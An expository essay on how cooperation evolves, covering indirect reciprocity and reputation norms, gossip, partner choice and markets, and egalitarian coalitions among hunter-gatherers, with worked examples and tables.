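In large groups, it is harder for people to know one another's records. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act, whatever the size of the group. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100, even though the number of meetings rose in proportion to group size. Nowak and Sigmund suggested that language helped people to overcome this limit, since they can hear about acts they did not see. People in groups of intermediate size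 may also rely on direct reciprocity, which *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) found to persist alongside indirect reciprocity in such groups.

The exact threshold for q depends on the model. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports that when reputations and help both come in degrees, incomplete information mainly slows a population's approach to its long-run state and does not change the overall conclusion. Another assumption is how agents treat strangers who have no record. Discriminators give them the benefit of the doubt, as do the agents that learn by trial and error in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026). Cheats can exploit this if they can pass for strangers.

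### The cost of refusing a cheat

A more basic problem with image scoring is that a player who refuses to help a known defector gets the same bad mark as one who refuses anybody else. With b = 3, c = 1 and every score known, a player who turns away a defector saves 1 and then loses 3 on average. A player who cares only about payoffs should therefore help the defector, but if everyone does so, nobody punishes defection.

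Better information does not solve this problem, because it gives players no selfish reason to discriminate. A good score is worth qb however the player earned it, so a selfish player does best by helping everybody, including defectors, when qb is greater than c, and by helping nobody when qb is less than c.

The problem stays hidden while everybody has a good score, because discriminators have nobody to refuse. It appears when someone means to help but fails, and gets a bad score. A discriminator who then refuses that person also gets a bad score, so the next discriminator refuses the first discriminator. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later theoretical work, by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, which found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once people make such mistakes.

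### Rules that consider whom a person refused

The economist Robert Sugden had described a better rule in 1986. Under his rule, everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping others who are in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm one's own standing. Nowak and Sigmund thought this came close to how human communities work, but they worried about errors of perception, because an observer who sees a refusal has to know whether the recipient was in bad standing.

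Theorists sort such rules by the information they use. Image scoring is a first-order rule because it considers only what the donor did. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, so a donor can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation and still keep a good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls this justified punishment. A third-order rule also considers the donor's previous reputation.

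Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules, up to the third order, that sustain cooperation. If each person is judged either good or bad, a donor and recipient can meet in four combinations. For each, a rule must state whether the donor should help, how others will judge the donor for helping, and how they will judge a refusal. That makes twelve two-way choices, or 4,096 possible rules. They found eight, now called the leading eight, that produce almost full cooperation and resist any rare alternative, as long as mistakes are rare and everyone agrees on who is good.

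*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight rules have in common. Good people help other good people and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse a bad one and stay good, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one. The rules differ on whether a good person may help a bad one, and on what should happen when two bad people meet. The table shows one of them, consistent standing.

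| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Bad | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Help | Good | Bad |

Suppose Bill refuses to help Rose, who has a good reputation. His own reputation becomes bad. Ann, who has a good reputation, meets Bill next and must refuse to help him to keep it. Bill becomes good again the next time he helps as a donor, unless everyone else considers him bad for some new reason.

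In every row, a selfish player does best by discriminating as this rule prescribes. When mistakes are rare, a good reputation is worth one benefit, or 3 points if b = 3. A good donor who meets a good recipient gives up 1 point to keep a reputation worth 3. A good donor who meets a bad recipient keeps that reputation by refusing, and gives up nothing. A bad donor gives up 1 point to gain a good reputation.

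Changing only the last row gives stern judging, the norm that Pacheco and colleagues studied. Under this norm, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient should refuse to help, and becomes good by refusing. This difference matters a great deal once people can disagree.

As long as they agree, such rules can withstand quite frequent mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out exactly how frequent for stern judging and for simple standing, which approves of anything a donor does to a bad recipient. Let m be the chance that the whole community gives a donor the wrong reputation, e the chance that a donor who means to help fails, and d the chance that a refusal passes for help. Both rules are stable when

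b/c > 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

If all three chances are 10 percent, the benefit needs to be only 1.54 times the cost. Earlier simulations often ranked stern judging as the most successful of the eight, but its condition is the same as simple standing's. The researchers suggest that stern judging does better because players who deviate from it lose more.

### When observers disagree

All these results assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each person. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, this amounts to assuming that a central authority assigns reputations and the whole population adopts them. But most people judge for themselves, from what they happen to see.

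One private mistake can then lead to many others. Suppose Ann wrongly believes Bill is bad, while everybody else thinks he is good. Ann refuses to help him, which she thinks is right. The others see her refuse a good man and decide she is bad. They start refusing to help her, and anyone who still thinks well of Ann now thinks badly of them.

How fast disagreement spreads depends on the rule. Two observers who use stern judging and disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, because each approves of the act the other condemns. Under simple standing, they disagree only if the donor refuses to help, since both approve of helping. Under image scoring, they agree either way, as long as both see the act correctly. Judging donors partly by the recipient's reputation therefore lets a rule distinguish punishment from cheating, but also lets one error lead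 to another.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all eight rules under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, players saw 90 percent of other people's acts and misread 5 percent of those they saw. The first simulations mixed 30 players who followed the rule being tested with 30 who always helped and 30 who always refused. Players who used stern judging ended up with opinions of one another that were no better than chance. Those who used a related rule called judging came to regard everyone as bad.

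Four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, also give a good reputation to a bad player who refuses to help another bad player, so defectors could earn good reputations by refusing to help each other. Followers of these rules regarded 31 to 50 percent of defectors as good, depending on the rule.

The researchers then let 50 players imitate whoever was earning more. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Each rule competed only with always helping and always refusing. The table shows the share of time, over the long run, that players followed the rule and the share that they always refused. They always helped for the small remainder.

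| Rule | Followed the rule | Always refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Consistent standing (L2) | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Simple standing (L3) | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Stern judging (L6) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Staying (L7) | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Judging (L8) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The figure for judging is misleading, because its followers regarded everybody as bad and never helped. Only consistent standing competed successfully, and even then Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation rarely rose above 65 percent. A shortage of information can't explain these failures, because with q at 0.9 and b/c at 5, the players knew far more than the condition q > c/b requires. However, they disagreed about who was good and who was bad.

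### Gossip, public records and finer judgements

People can settle some of their disagreements by talking. Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin modelled this in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2024). In one version, people compare opinions with randomly chosen peers, and in another they consult a single source. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, and the researchers derived the minimum amount of gossip needed for enough agreement to keep cooperation stable. Biased gossip could help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

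But agents who gossip have interests of their own, so *The Reciprocity Gradient* treats what an agent says about others as a second decision, alongside how it treats them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore second-hand information when it became unreliable, so a community of liars loses much of the benefit of gossip and its members have to rely on their own experience. Researchers have also begun to study gossip among LLM agents, for instance in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026).

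A public record, such as a credit file or a seller's rating, gives everybody the same verdict, which doesn't have to be very accurate. In simulations, stern judging withstood a 10 percent rate of wrong verdicts when everyone shared them, but collapsed when individuals privately misread 5 percent of what they saw. The models differ in other ways, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that agreement matters more than accuracy. Online commerce depends largely on such records, and buyers respond to sellers' reputations, according to *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*. A good record can also help a seller attract partners.

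Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a different way to reduce confusion. When people hold private opinions and do not gossip, they find it hard to tell a defector from someone who refuses help only to defectors. Pires added artificial agents that help people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. These agents can interact with many more people than a human can, so observers get more chances to see how each person treats the agents. In the model, this widened the gap in reputation between defectors and everyone else, and people cooperated more. The result also depends on assuming that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other humans by their intentions. In an earlier model with public reputations, artificial agents that helped everybody reduced cooperation because they made it more profitable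 for people to defect.

Other researchers have changed the rules of judgement. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score, and players helped anyone whose score was above a threshold. Misreading one act changes a player's score by a point but usually leaves it on the same side of the threshold, so two observers can disagree slightly about the score and still treat that player the same way. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, studied rules that assign reputations partly by chance, and rules that update the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's.

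Random forgiveness can remove the penalty for refusing a defector. Glynatsi and colleagues discuss a rule called generous scoring, which always approves of help and forgives some refusals at random. With b = 3, c = 1 and no mistakes, it forgives two thirds of them. A refusal saves 1 point but carries a one-in-three chance of losing 3, so the gain and loss cancel on average. Players therefore lose nothing on average by refusing a defector. But defectors also earn as much as everybody else, so selection does not drive them out.

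All these studies give the agents a rule to follow. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents learn how to judge each other. Each agent on a grid plays with its four neighbours and then rates them, learning how to do both. The researchers report that shared standards emerged and cooperation increased. However, their training method multiplies part of an agent's reward by its reputation, so agents benefit automatically from a good reputation, whereas in Nowak and Sigmund's model they benefit only if other players choose to reward it. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can come to agree on a standard than that selfish agents would act on one.

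### What people do

In *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* (2000), Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had 79 students play a game much like the model. A donation cost the donor one or two Swiss francs, depending on the group, and gave the recipient four. The players knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so nobody could expect a direct return. Before deciding, donors saw how often the recipient had given to others, and they gave more often to recipients with generous records. Phelps cites the experiment as evidence that people use image scores.

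People who help generous strangers may want to reward generosity, or they may want a good record of their own. Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game* (2009). At any time, only half of their subjects had a record that others could see. Subjects without a visible record could gain nothing by helping, but some still favoured recipients who had helped others. Subjects helped much more when their own record was visible, so self-interest also had a large effect. Those who helped strategically earned more than those who did not, which makes it harder to explain how unselfish reciprocity could have evolved.

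Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak tested the effect of reputation outside the laboratory in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013). They worked with an American electricity company that wanted households to join a scheme to prevent blackouts. The scheme benefits everyone on the network, whether or not they take part. The researchers posted sign-up sheets where neighbours could see them. Some residents had to sign up with their names, and others with a code that hid their identity. Among 2,413 people, those who had to give their names were three times as likely to join. The effect was more than four times that of the $25 payment the company had previously offered.

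This is good evidence that people cooperate more when others can see what they do. It is weaker evidence about strangers, because neighbours meet again and can reward or punish each other directly. Researchers also do not know how closely people's judgements match the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues think human behaviour is largely consistent with the principles the eight rules share, but they note mixed evidence on whether people approve of someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation.

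### Why a name has to last

A reputation can deter cheating only if the cheat has to keep it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, examines what happens when people can easily get a new name, as they often can online. In the model of image scoring, donors help anyone they know nothing about, so a player who takes a new name after each refusal to help saves c every time and still receives b from every discriminator, even if discriminators know the record of every name.

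The obvious defence is to distrust newcomers. Suppose everyone refuses to help a player with a new name the first time that player needs it. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cheat who refuses to help someone and then changes names saves 1 but loses 3, so cheats no longer gain by changing names. But each honest newcomer also loses 3, because nobody can tell them from a renamed cheat. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". They proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation in a large population where players come and go, can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes.

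An entry fee would let people trust newcomers at once, since a cheat would have to pay again for each new name. But it would keep out honest people who expect to gain less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick's other proposal is a free name that its owner cannot replace. An organisation would check that each person receives only one name per marketplace, and encryption would keep it from learning which name belongs to whom. People could then stay anonymous but could not escape their records within that marketplace.

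## The case for mutual gain: trade and the choice of partners

Repetition and reputation both deter cheats by putting future help at risk. If that help is worth little, a cheat has little to lose, however often the players meet and however well they know each other's records. Cooperation therefore also needs a surplus, meaning that the receiver must gain more from the help than the giver loses by providing it.

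### Why cooperation needs a surplus

In the donation game, the threshold for both repetition and reputation is c/b, so it rises as the surplus shrinks. In the table, c stays at 1 while b falls.

| Benefit b | Each player's gain if both give | Threshold c/b | Average match length at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
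| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no finite length |

When the recipient gains only as much as the giver loses (b = c), a gift just moves a benefit from one person to another. Giving is then not worthwhile if there is any chance that the players won't meet again, however long they expect to continue. When the recipient gains less than the giver loses (b < c), two players who both give end up worse off than if both had refused.

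Fixed neighbourhoods protect cooperators in simulations, but in experiments they do not seem to be enough to sustain cooperation among people. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists several possible reasons. One is that the surplus from cooperating was too small in the experiments, because the benefit to the recipient (b) was too low relative to the cost to the cooperator (c).

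Two agents have nothing to cooperate about when their interests are directly opposed. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. No outcome is better than another for both players, so they have no bargain to protect with threats or promises, and repeating the game doesn't create one. Few real conflicts are purely zero-sum. Two farmers who claim the same field want opposite things, but both would rather avoid an expensive lawsuit.

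People can also create a surplus by moving existing goods to whoever needs them most. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) gives the example of the mutual fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. Every member paid in, and only those whose houses burned got anything back. Membership was still worthwhile because a dollar matters much more to someone who has just lost a house.

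### Comparative advantage

An agent who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, an argument the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose A can make 6 tools or 6 meals in a day, while B can make 1 tool or 3 meals. A is better at both, but A gives up only one meal to make a tool, while B gives up three. Both therefore gain if B buys a tool from A for more than one meal and less than three.

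The table covers two days of work. Working alone, A and B each spend one day making tools and one day cooking meals. When they trade, B only cooks, A makes one extra tool, and B gives A two meals for it.

| | Working alone | What each makes in order to trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 tools, 6 meals | 7 tools, 5 meals | 6 tools, 7 meals |
| B | 1 tool, 3 meals | 0 tools, 6 meals | 1 tool, 4 meals |

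Each ends up with the same number of tools as before and one more meal, without working longer. They gain because they give up different numbers of meals to make a tool. If B could make 3 tools or 3 meals a day, B would be more productive than before, but both would give up one meal per tool and would gain nothing by trading.

If A and B must hand over their goods separately, the trade is also a prisoner's dilemma. At two meals per tool, an honest exchange gives each of them a gain worth one meal. B could gain three by taking the tool and keeping the meals, and A could gain two by taking the meals and keeping the tool. With permanent retaliation, the formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives a threshold of 1/2 for A and 2/3 for B. At 2.5 meals per tool, A's threshold falls to 0.4, but B's rises to 0.83 because B now gains only half a meal from each honest exchange. A lopsided price therefore makes honest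 trade harder to sustain for the partner with the smaller share, unless the two can sign a binding contract, as LLM agents can in some experiments.

### Choosing partners instead of policing them

A tit-for-tat player punishes a cheat but stays in the relationship. Baumard and colleagues call this partner control, and they contrast it with partner choice, in which the victim leaves and finds somebody better. While retaliation lasts, both players lose the benefits of cooperation. A victim who leaves only has to search for a new partner, and leaving works even if the victim doesn't care what happens to the cheat.

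Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish called clients, are an example of partner choice. A cleaner can cheat by eating the client's protective mucus, and a cheated client tends to switch to another cleaner if it can reach one. Clients also watch how cleaners treat others, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is nearby. According to *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, clients with only one cleaner within reach queue for service or come back later, while clients with a choice of cleaners usually do neither.

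Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, argued that biologists had paid too much attention to how animals catch cheats and too little to how they choose among offers. They illustrated the difference with an imaginary snake that nests in the desert and a bird whose tail can shade the snake's eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird needs the snake's nest to breed. It would raise six young if its tail were no burden, but a short tail reduces that to five and a long tail to three.

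If only one bird applies, the snake does better to accept it however long its tail is, so the bird grows a short tail and raises five young. If two birds apply, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or either one if their tails match. The table shows the average payoff to the bird whose choice is given by the row.

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
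| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

The birds face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, so both grow long tails. The snake now gets six surviving eggs instead of four, without punishing anyone or remembering anything, but competition has eliminated the birds' whole average gain.

One extra applicant is not always enough in a large population. In Noë and Hammerstein's larger model, traders on one side have something of fixed value x to offer, and those on the other side give up h to make a good offer or l to make a poor one. If choosers lose little by comparing offers, poor offers can persist until those who make them outnumber the choosers by about (x − l)/(x − h) to one. With the birds' figures (x = 6, l = 1, h = 3), that ratio is five to three. If choosers lose a lot by comparing offers, poor offers can persist at much higher ratios because being choosy isn't worth the loss.

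Insects seem to respond to supply and demand in this way. Female scorpionflies mate with males that bring them dead insects. They reject males with small prey when many males are offering prey, and accept prey of any size when few are. Some caterpillars feed nectar to ants that protect them. In an experiment by Leimar and Axén, caterpillars kept singly produced more nectar when the number of ants rose from one to two, but less when there were many ants.

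Hammerstein and Noë (2016) stressed in *Biological trade and markets* that mutual benefit alone doesn't explain biological trade, since an animal may turn down a good deal for a better one. Noë and Hammerstein noted in 1994 that partner choice also helps cheats who move on before their victims can retaliate. Choice therefore works best when animals or people know something about a new partner's past.

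Baumard and colleagues think that early humans could choose partners this way, because present-day hunter-gatherers do. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people who quarrel often move to another camp. According to the anthropologist Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf, a Chenchu man in India could usually join two or three other groups, but one with a bad enough reputation might find that none would keep him for long. Present-day groups are an uncertain guide to ancient ones, but they show that partner choice can work without courts or police.

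### Partners who need each other

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and four colleagues gave mutual need a larger role in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012). According to their interdependence hypothesis, early humans came to rely on food they could get only by working together. Each person then had a direct interest in the welfare of possible partners, and people avoided those who took more than their share. Later, as groups grew and competed, people came to depend on their group as a whole and developed shared conventions and norms.

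A joint hunt can be what game theorists call a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people who hunt large game together get 4 meals each, one who gathers plants gets 2, and one who hunts alone gets nothing. If one person hunts, the other does better by hunting than by gathering, so neither is tempted to let the other down. But they still need trust, because hunting yields more meals on average than gathering only if the chance that the other will turn up is greater than one half.

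An agent who needs a partner can also gain by helping one who never deliberately returns the favour. Suppose a share s of any benefit to the partner comes back to the helper, because a well-fed partner hunts better next week. The helper then gains when s exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of the benefit has to come back. This return depends on the partner being hard to replace, whereas partner choice depends on having alternatives. Baumard and colleagues also argue that concern for people whose welfare affects one's own leads to favouritism, as it does among friends, and that fairness requires impartiality. Interdependence therefore explains loyalty to a few partners more easily than fair treatment of many.

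### How outside options divide the surplus

An outside option is what an agent can get without its current partner. Baumard and colleagues use outside options to explain why people so often think equal contributions deserve equal shares. A simple model shows how this could work.

Two people can catch 10 meals' worth of fish together. One of them happens to have a boat that day and offers the other y meals, take it or leave it. If the other has nowhere else to go, even one meal is better than none, so a split of 9 to 1 can last. Now suppose that anyone can leave and find a new partner at a cost of k meals, and that everyone is equally likely to have the boat next time. A person who leaves has an even chance of getting 10 − y or y, so leaving is worth

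½(10 − y) + ½y − k = 5 − k.

The result is the same whatever split is customary. The person without a boat refuses anything below 5 − k, where k is the number of meals lost in finding a new partner, and the boat owner has no reason to offer more. If k is half a meal, the boat owner gets 5.5 meals and the other person gets 4.5. If k is three meals, the split is 8 to 2. As k approaches zero, the split approaches 5 to 5, even though the boat owner can still set the terms on the day.

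Freedom to leave does not produce equal shares if the same people always own the boats. Someone who never has a boat can expect only the customary share elsewhere, minus what they lose by searching. Each owner can therefore offer slightly less than the customary share without losing the crew, and as all owners do this, the customary share falls towards nothing. If the crew could compare several offers at once, owners would have to outbid each other. Otherwise, shares become equal when both sides have equal prospects elsewhere.

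The same reasoning explains why unequal contributions lead to unequal shares. If A puts in three days of work and B puts in one, A should get three times as much. If A got less, A would do better to spend those three days taking B's role in three other ventures. Talented people should also get more, because any venture they join will be productive. Baumard and colleagues cite simulations by Chiang in which fair division emerged once individuals could choose partners, in a setting where partner control alone would have led to the opposite.

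Other researchers accept much of this account but think it is incomplete. Roberts (2013) argues in *Competitive morality* that mutual benefit is only part of the explanation, and that people also invest in behaviour that makes them more desirable than their rivals, which may mean giving more than an equal share. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, points out that human fairness often sets merit aside to help the needy, who may have little to offer as partners. He also argues that partner choice can't fully explain why human morality is so distinctive, because fish and insects choose partners too.

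### Experiments in which people can drop a partner

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested partner choice with 785 people in 40 online sessions of about 20 people. In every round, each person could pay 50 units per neighbour to give all their neighbours 100 units each. In some sessions the network stayed fixed, and in others a computer reshuffled it at random. In the rest, people could make or break links after seeing how others had behaved, with either 10 or 30 percent of pairs open to change each round.

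Cooperation stayed high only when people could revise their links often. It declined when they could rarely revise them, and also in the fixed and randomly reshuffled networks. With frequent revisions, people tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators, so defectors lost partners. Random reshuffling didn't help, so the benefit came from being able to choose partners.

It is less clear how quickly people should be able to change partners. Wang, Suri and Watts, in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, had groups of 24 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that letting players change partners even slowly raised cooperation considerably, and that further increases in speed added progressively less. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and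 found that cooperation peaked at intermediate rates. When links changed too quickly, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them. People then defected too, because it was the only way they had left to punish defectors.

People must also be able to leave one partner without losing the others. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Cooperators formed clusters, but these broke up within a few rounds because those at the edges got tired of being cheated. To get away from a defector, players on the grid had to change neighbourhoods, whereas players who can cut links can drop that defector alone.

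These experiments show that partner choice changes behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about motives. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, people in fairly fixed networks tended to copy both cooperation and selfishness from their neighbours. Where they had more control over their links, they still copied selfishness, but they often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours were doing. People who wanted to attract new partners would behave this way even if they didn't care about the partners they had.

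### Do markets make people fairer?

If partner choice rewards fair dealing, people who often trade with strangers might learn to treat strangers fairly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), with more than 2,000 people from 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. They measured a community's market integration as the share of calories its households bought rather than produced.

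The participants played three games with real money and anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum and the second person must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second person can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In the third game, a third person can pay to punish the one who made the division. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Hadza, who bought almost none of their food, to nearly half in a town in Missouri, where people bought all of theirs.

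People in more market-dependent communities made more equal offers in all three games. Henrich explains in *Do markets make us fair, trusting* that this was still true after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, household size, sex, age, religion and community size. Religion was the only other factor that mattered consistently, with Christians and Muslims offering more than followers of local religions.

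The correlation may arise because fair-minded people are drawn to markets. Henrich responds with a study by Devesh Rustagi of Oromo herders in Ethiopia, who can't easily move closer to a market because customary rights tie them to their land. Henrich takes their willingness to cooperate with strangers as evidence that markets affect behaviour. The herders' limited mobility makes self-selection less likely, although communities near a market may differ in their schools, courts or contact with outsiders.

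The link is also weaker among individuals than among communities. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich et al., 2005), an earlier study of 15 small-scale societies, found that a person's own economic circumstances did not consistently predict how they played. This fits the idea that people learn their community's norms, but it also means that the main comparison is between a few communities that differ in many ways at once.

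Another objection is that people may share a sense of fairness but understand the game differently. The 2005 project found that people often played in ways that resembled their everyday dealings. Baumard and colleagues argue that a person's offer depends partly on who they think has a right to the money. Someone who sees it as a personal windfall may keep most of it, while someone who sees it as joint earnings may split it, even if both would divide a jointly caught fish the same way. The 2010 study is therefore good evidence that people in market societies treat anonymous strangers differently, but weaker evidence that markets make people fairer.

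### When mutual gain is not enough

A surplus gives both sides a reason to trade, but it doesn't determine how they divide it. A and B both gain at any price between one and three meals per tool. If A is the only toolmaker within reach and can commit to a price of 2.9 meals, B gains only a tenth of a meal per tool but still does better to accept. Baumard and colleagues quote the philosopher John Rawls, who says that cooperation involves shared interests, because everyone can live better than they would alone, and conflicting interests, because everyone prefers a larger share.

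The surplus can also disappear. If A learns to cook 18 meals a day instead of 6, A must give up three meals to make a tool, just as B must. A is now richer but has nothing to gain by trading with B. If both also need the same land or firewood, they become rivals.

Ants guard aphids from predators in return for honeydew, a sugary waste product. Noë and Hammerstein cite a 1954 experiment in which M. J. Way gave ants a better source of sugar, and the ants began to eat the aphids they had been tending. Some caterpillars are safe with ants as long as they make nectar, but they stop making it when they become butterflies, and in some species the ants may then eat them.

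Ants can also influence the terms of trade by keeping their partners from leaving. Some may suppress wing growth in the aphids they tend, which keeps many competing suppliers close to the nest. Noë and Hammerstein limited their model to markets in which no trader can drive off competitors or take goods by force, as dominant baboons take meat.

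## The case for equal power: coalitions against would-be dictators

The strong can take by force what others have to trade for. Several philosophers have therefore argued that justice depends on power being roughly equal, so that nobody can impose terms on everyone else.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people already have this equality, because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or in league with others who face the same danger. Nobody, however strong, is therefore safe without an agreement. Hobbes thought that equal ability also gives everyone an equal hope of winning, so people fight until they agree to obey a common power.

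In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. In his view, people follow rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and we would gain nothing by following those rules with creatures who could not resist us.

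The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people need a system of mutual restraint, and can have one, partly because nobody can dominate the others for long without help. Even the strongest person has to sleep. One of the background conditions of justice in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is that people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. These arguments explain when the strong have a selfish reason to accept fair terms. Someone can agree with them and still think it wrong to exploit people who can't fight back.

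### When the weak can outmatch the strong

Suppose three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and allies add their strengths together. The strongest can beat either of the others alone, but the two weaker agents have a combined strength of 5 and can beat it together. If the strongest agent instead has strength 10, the other two cannot win even as allies. An agent is safe from every coalition only if it is stronger than all the others combined. Six rivals with strength 2 each could beat the agent with strength 10, because their combined strength is 12.

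A coalition can be stronger than the sum of its members' strengths. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, use a rule from military theory that multiplies the average strength of a coalition's members by the square of their number. This equals the sum of their strengths times the number of members, so a pair is twice as strong as simple addition would make it. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight. The table shows how often allies with strengths 3 and 2 would win under simple addition and under this rule.

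| Strength of the lone opponent | If strengths simply add | If numbers count extra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 71% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% |

The difference grows quickly with the size of the group. Nine allies with an average strength of 2 have a combined strength of 18 if their strengths add, and 162 under the military rule. Hardly any individual could dominate a group that fought together in this way, so a would-be dictator depends on the others failing to unite.

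### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm uses coalitions to explain why hunter-gatherers in small nomadic bands, or at least the adult men, appear to treat each other as political equals. This is puzzling because chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have dominance hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms and states. Other anthropologists had explained the equality mainly by people's circumstances, such as constant movement, which prevents families from building up wealth. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) objected that egalitarian societies exist in many different environments, and argued that their members deliberately keep them equal.

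He calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. On this account, nomadic bands contain ambitious people, as any society does, but the rest of the band unites to dominate anyone who tries to take charge. Band members also share values that condemn bossiness, boasting and stinginess. Leaders know that others are watching, and this is usually enough to keep them modest and generous and to stop them from giving orders.

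Boehm's *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) surveys how people respond when somebody oversteps. The mildest responses are criticism and ridicule. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief". When a Hadza man tried to get others to work for him, they showed him they found it funny. When some Paliyan men in India claimed the gods' backing during a crisis, the others mocked both the men and the gods.

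People can also ignore a leader. The Arapaho of North America let one discredited chief keep his title but ignored his attempts to assert himself. In Australia, the Aranda sent an older man away for several weeks after he tried to take over other people's ritual rights. Sometimes a group finds it easier to leave. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his plans became almost suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent.

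The last resort is killing. According to the anthropologist Richard Lee, a !Kung community may execute an extremely aggressive man if the whole band agrees. Arctic communities killed repeat murderers, often choosing a relative of the murderer to do it so that no other family would have a death to avenge. Hadza men carry weapons that can kill large game, so they can ambush someone they fear or kill him in his sleep, much as Hart's argument suggests.

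Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, argues that projectile weapons made men more equal because a weaker man could kill a stronger one from a distance. Language also helped, since people could compare experiences and plan together before confronting a bully. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, add that marriage and gift exchange gave people contacts in other bands, which made it easier to leave a domineering leader.

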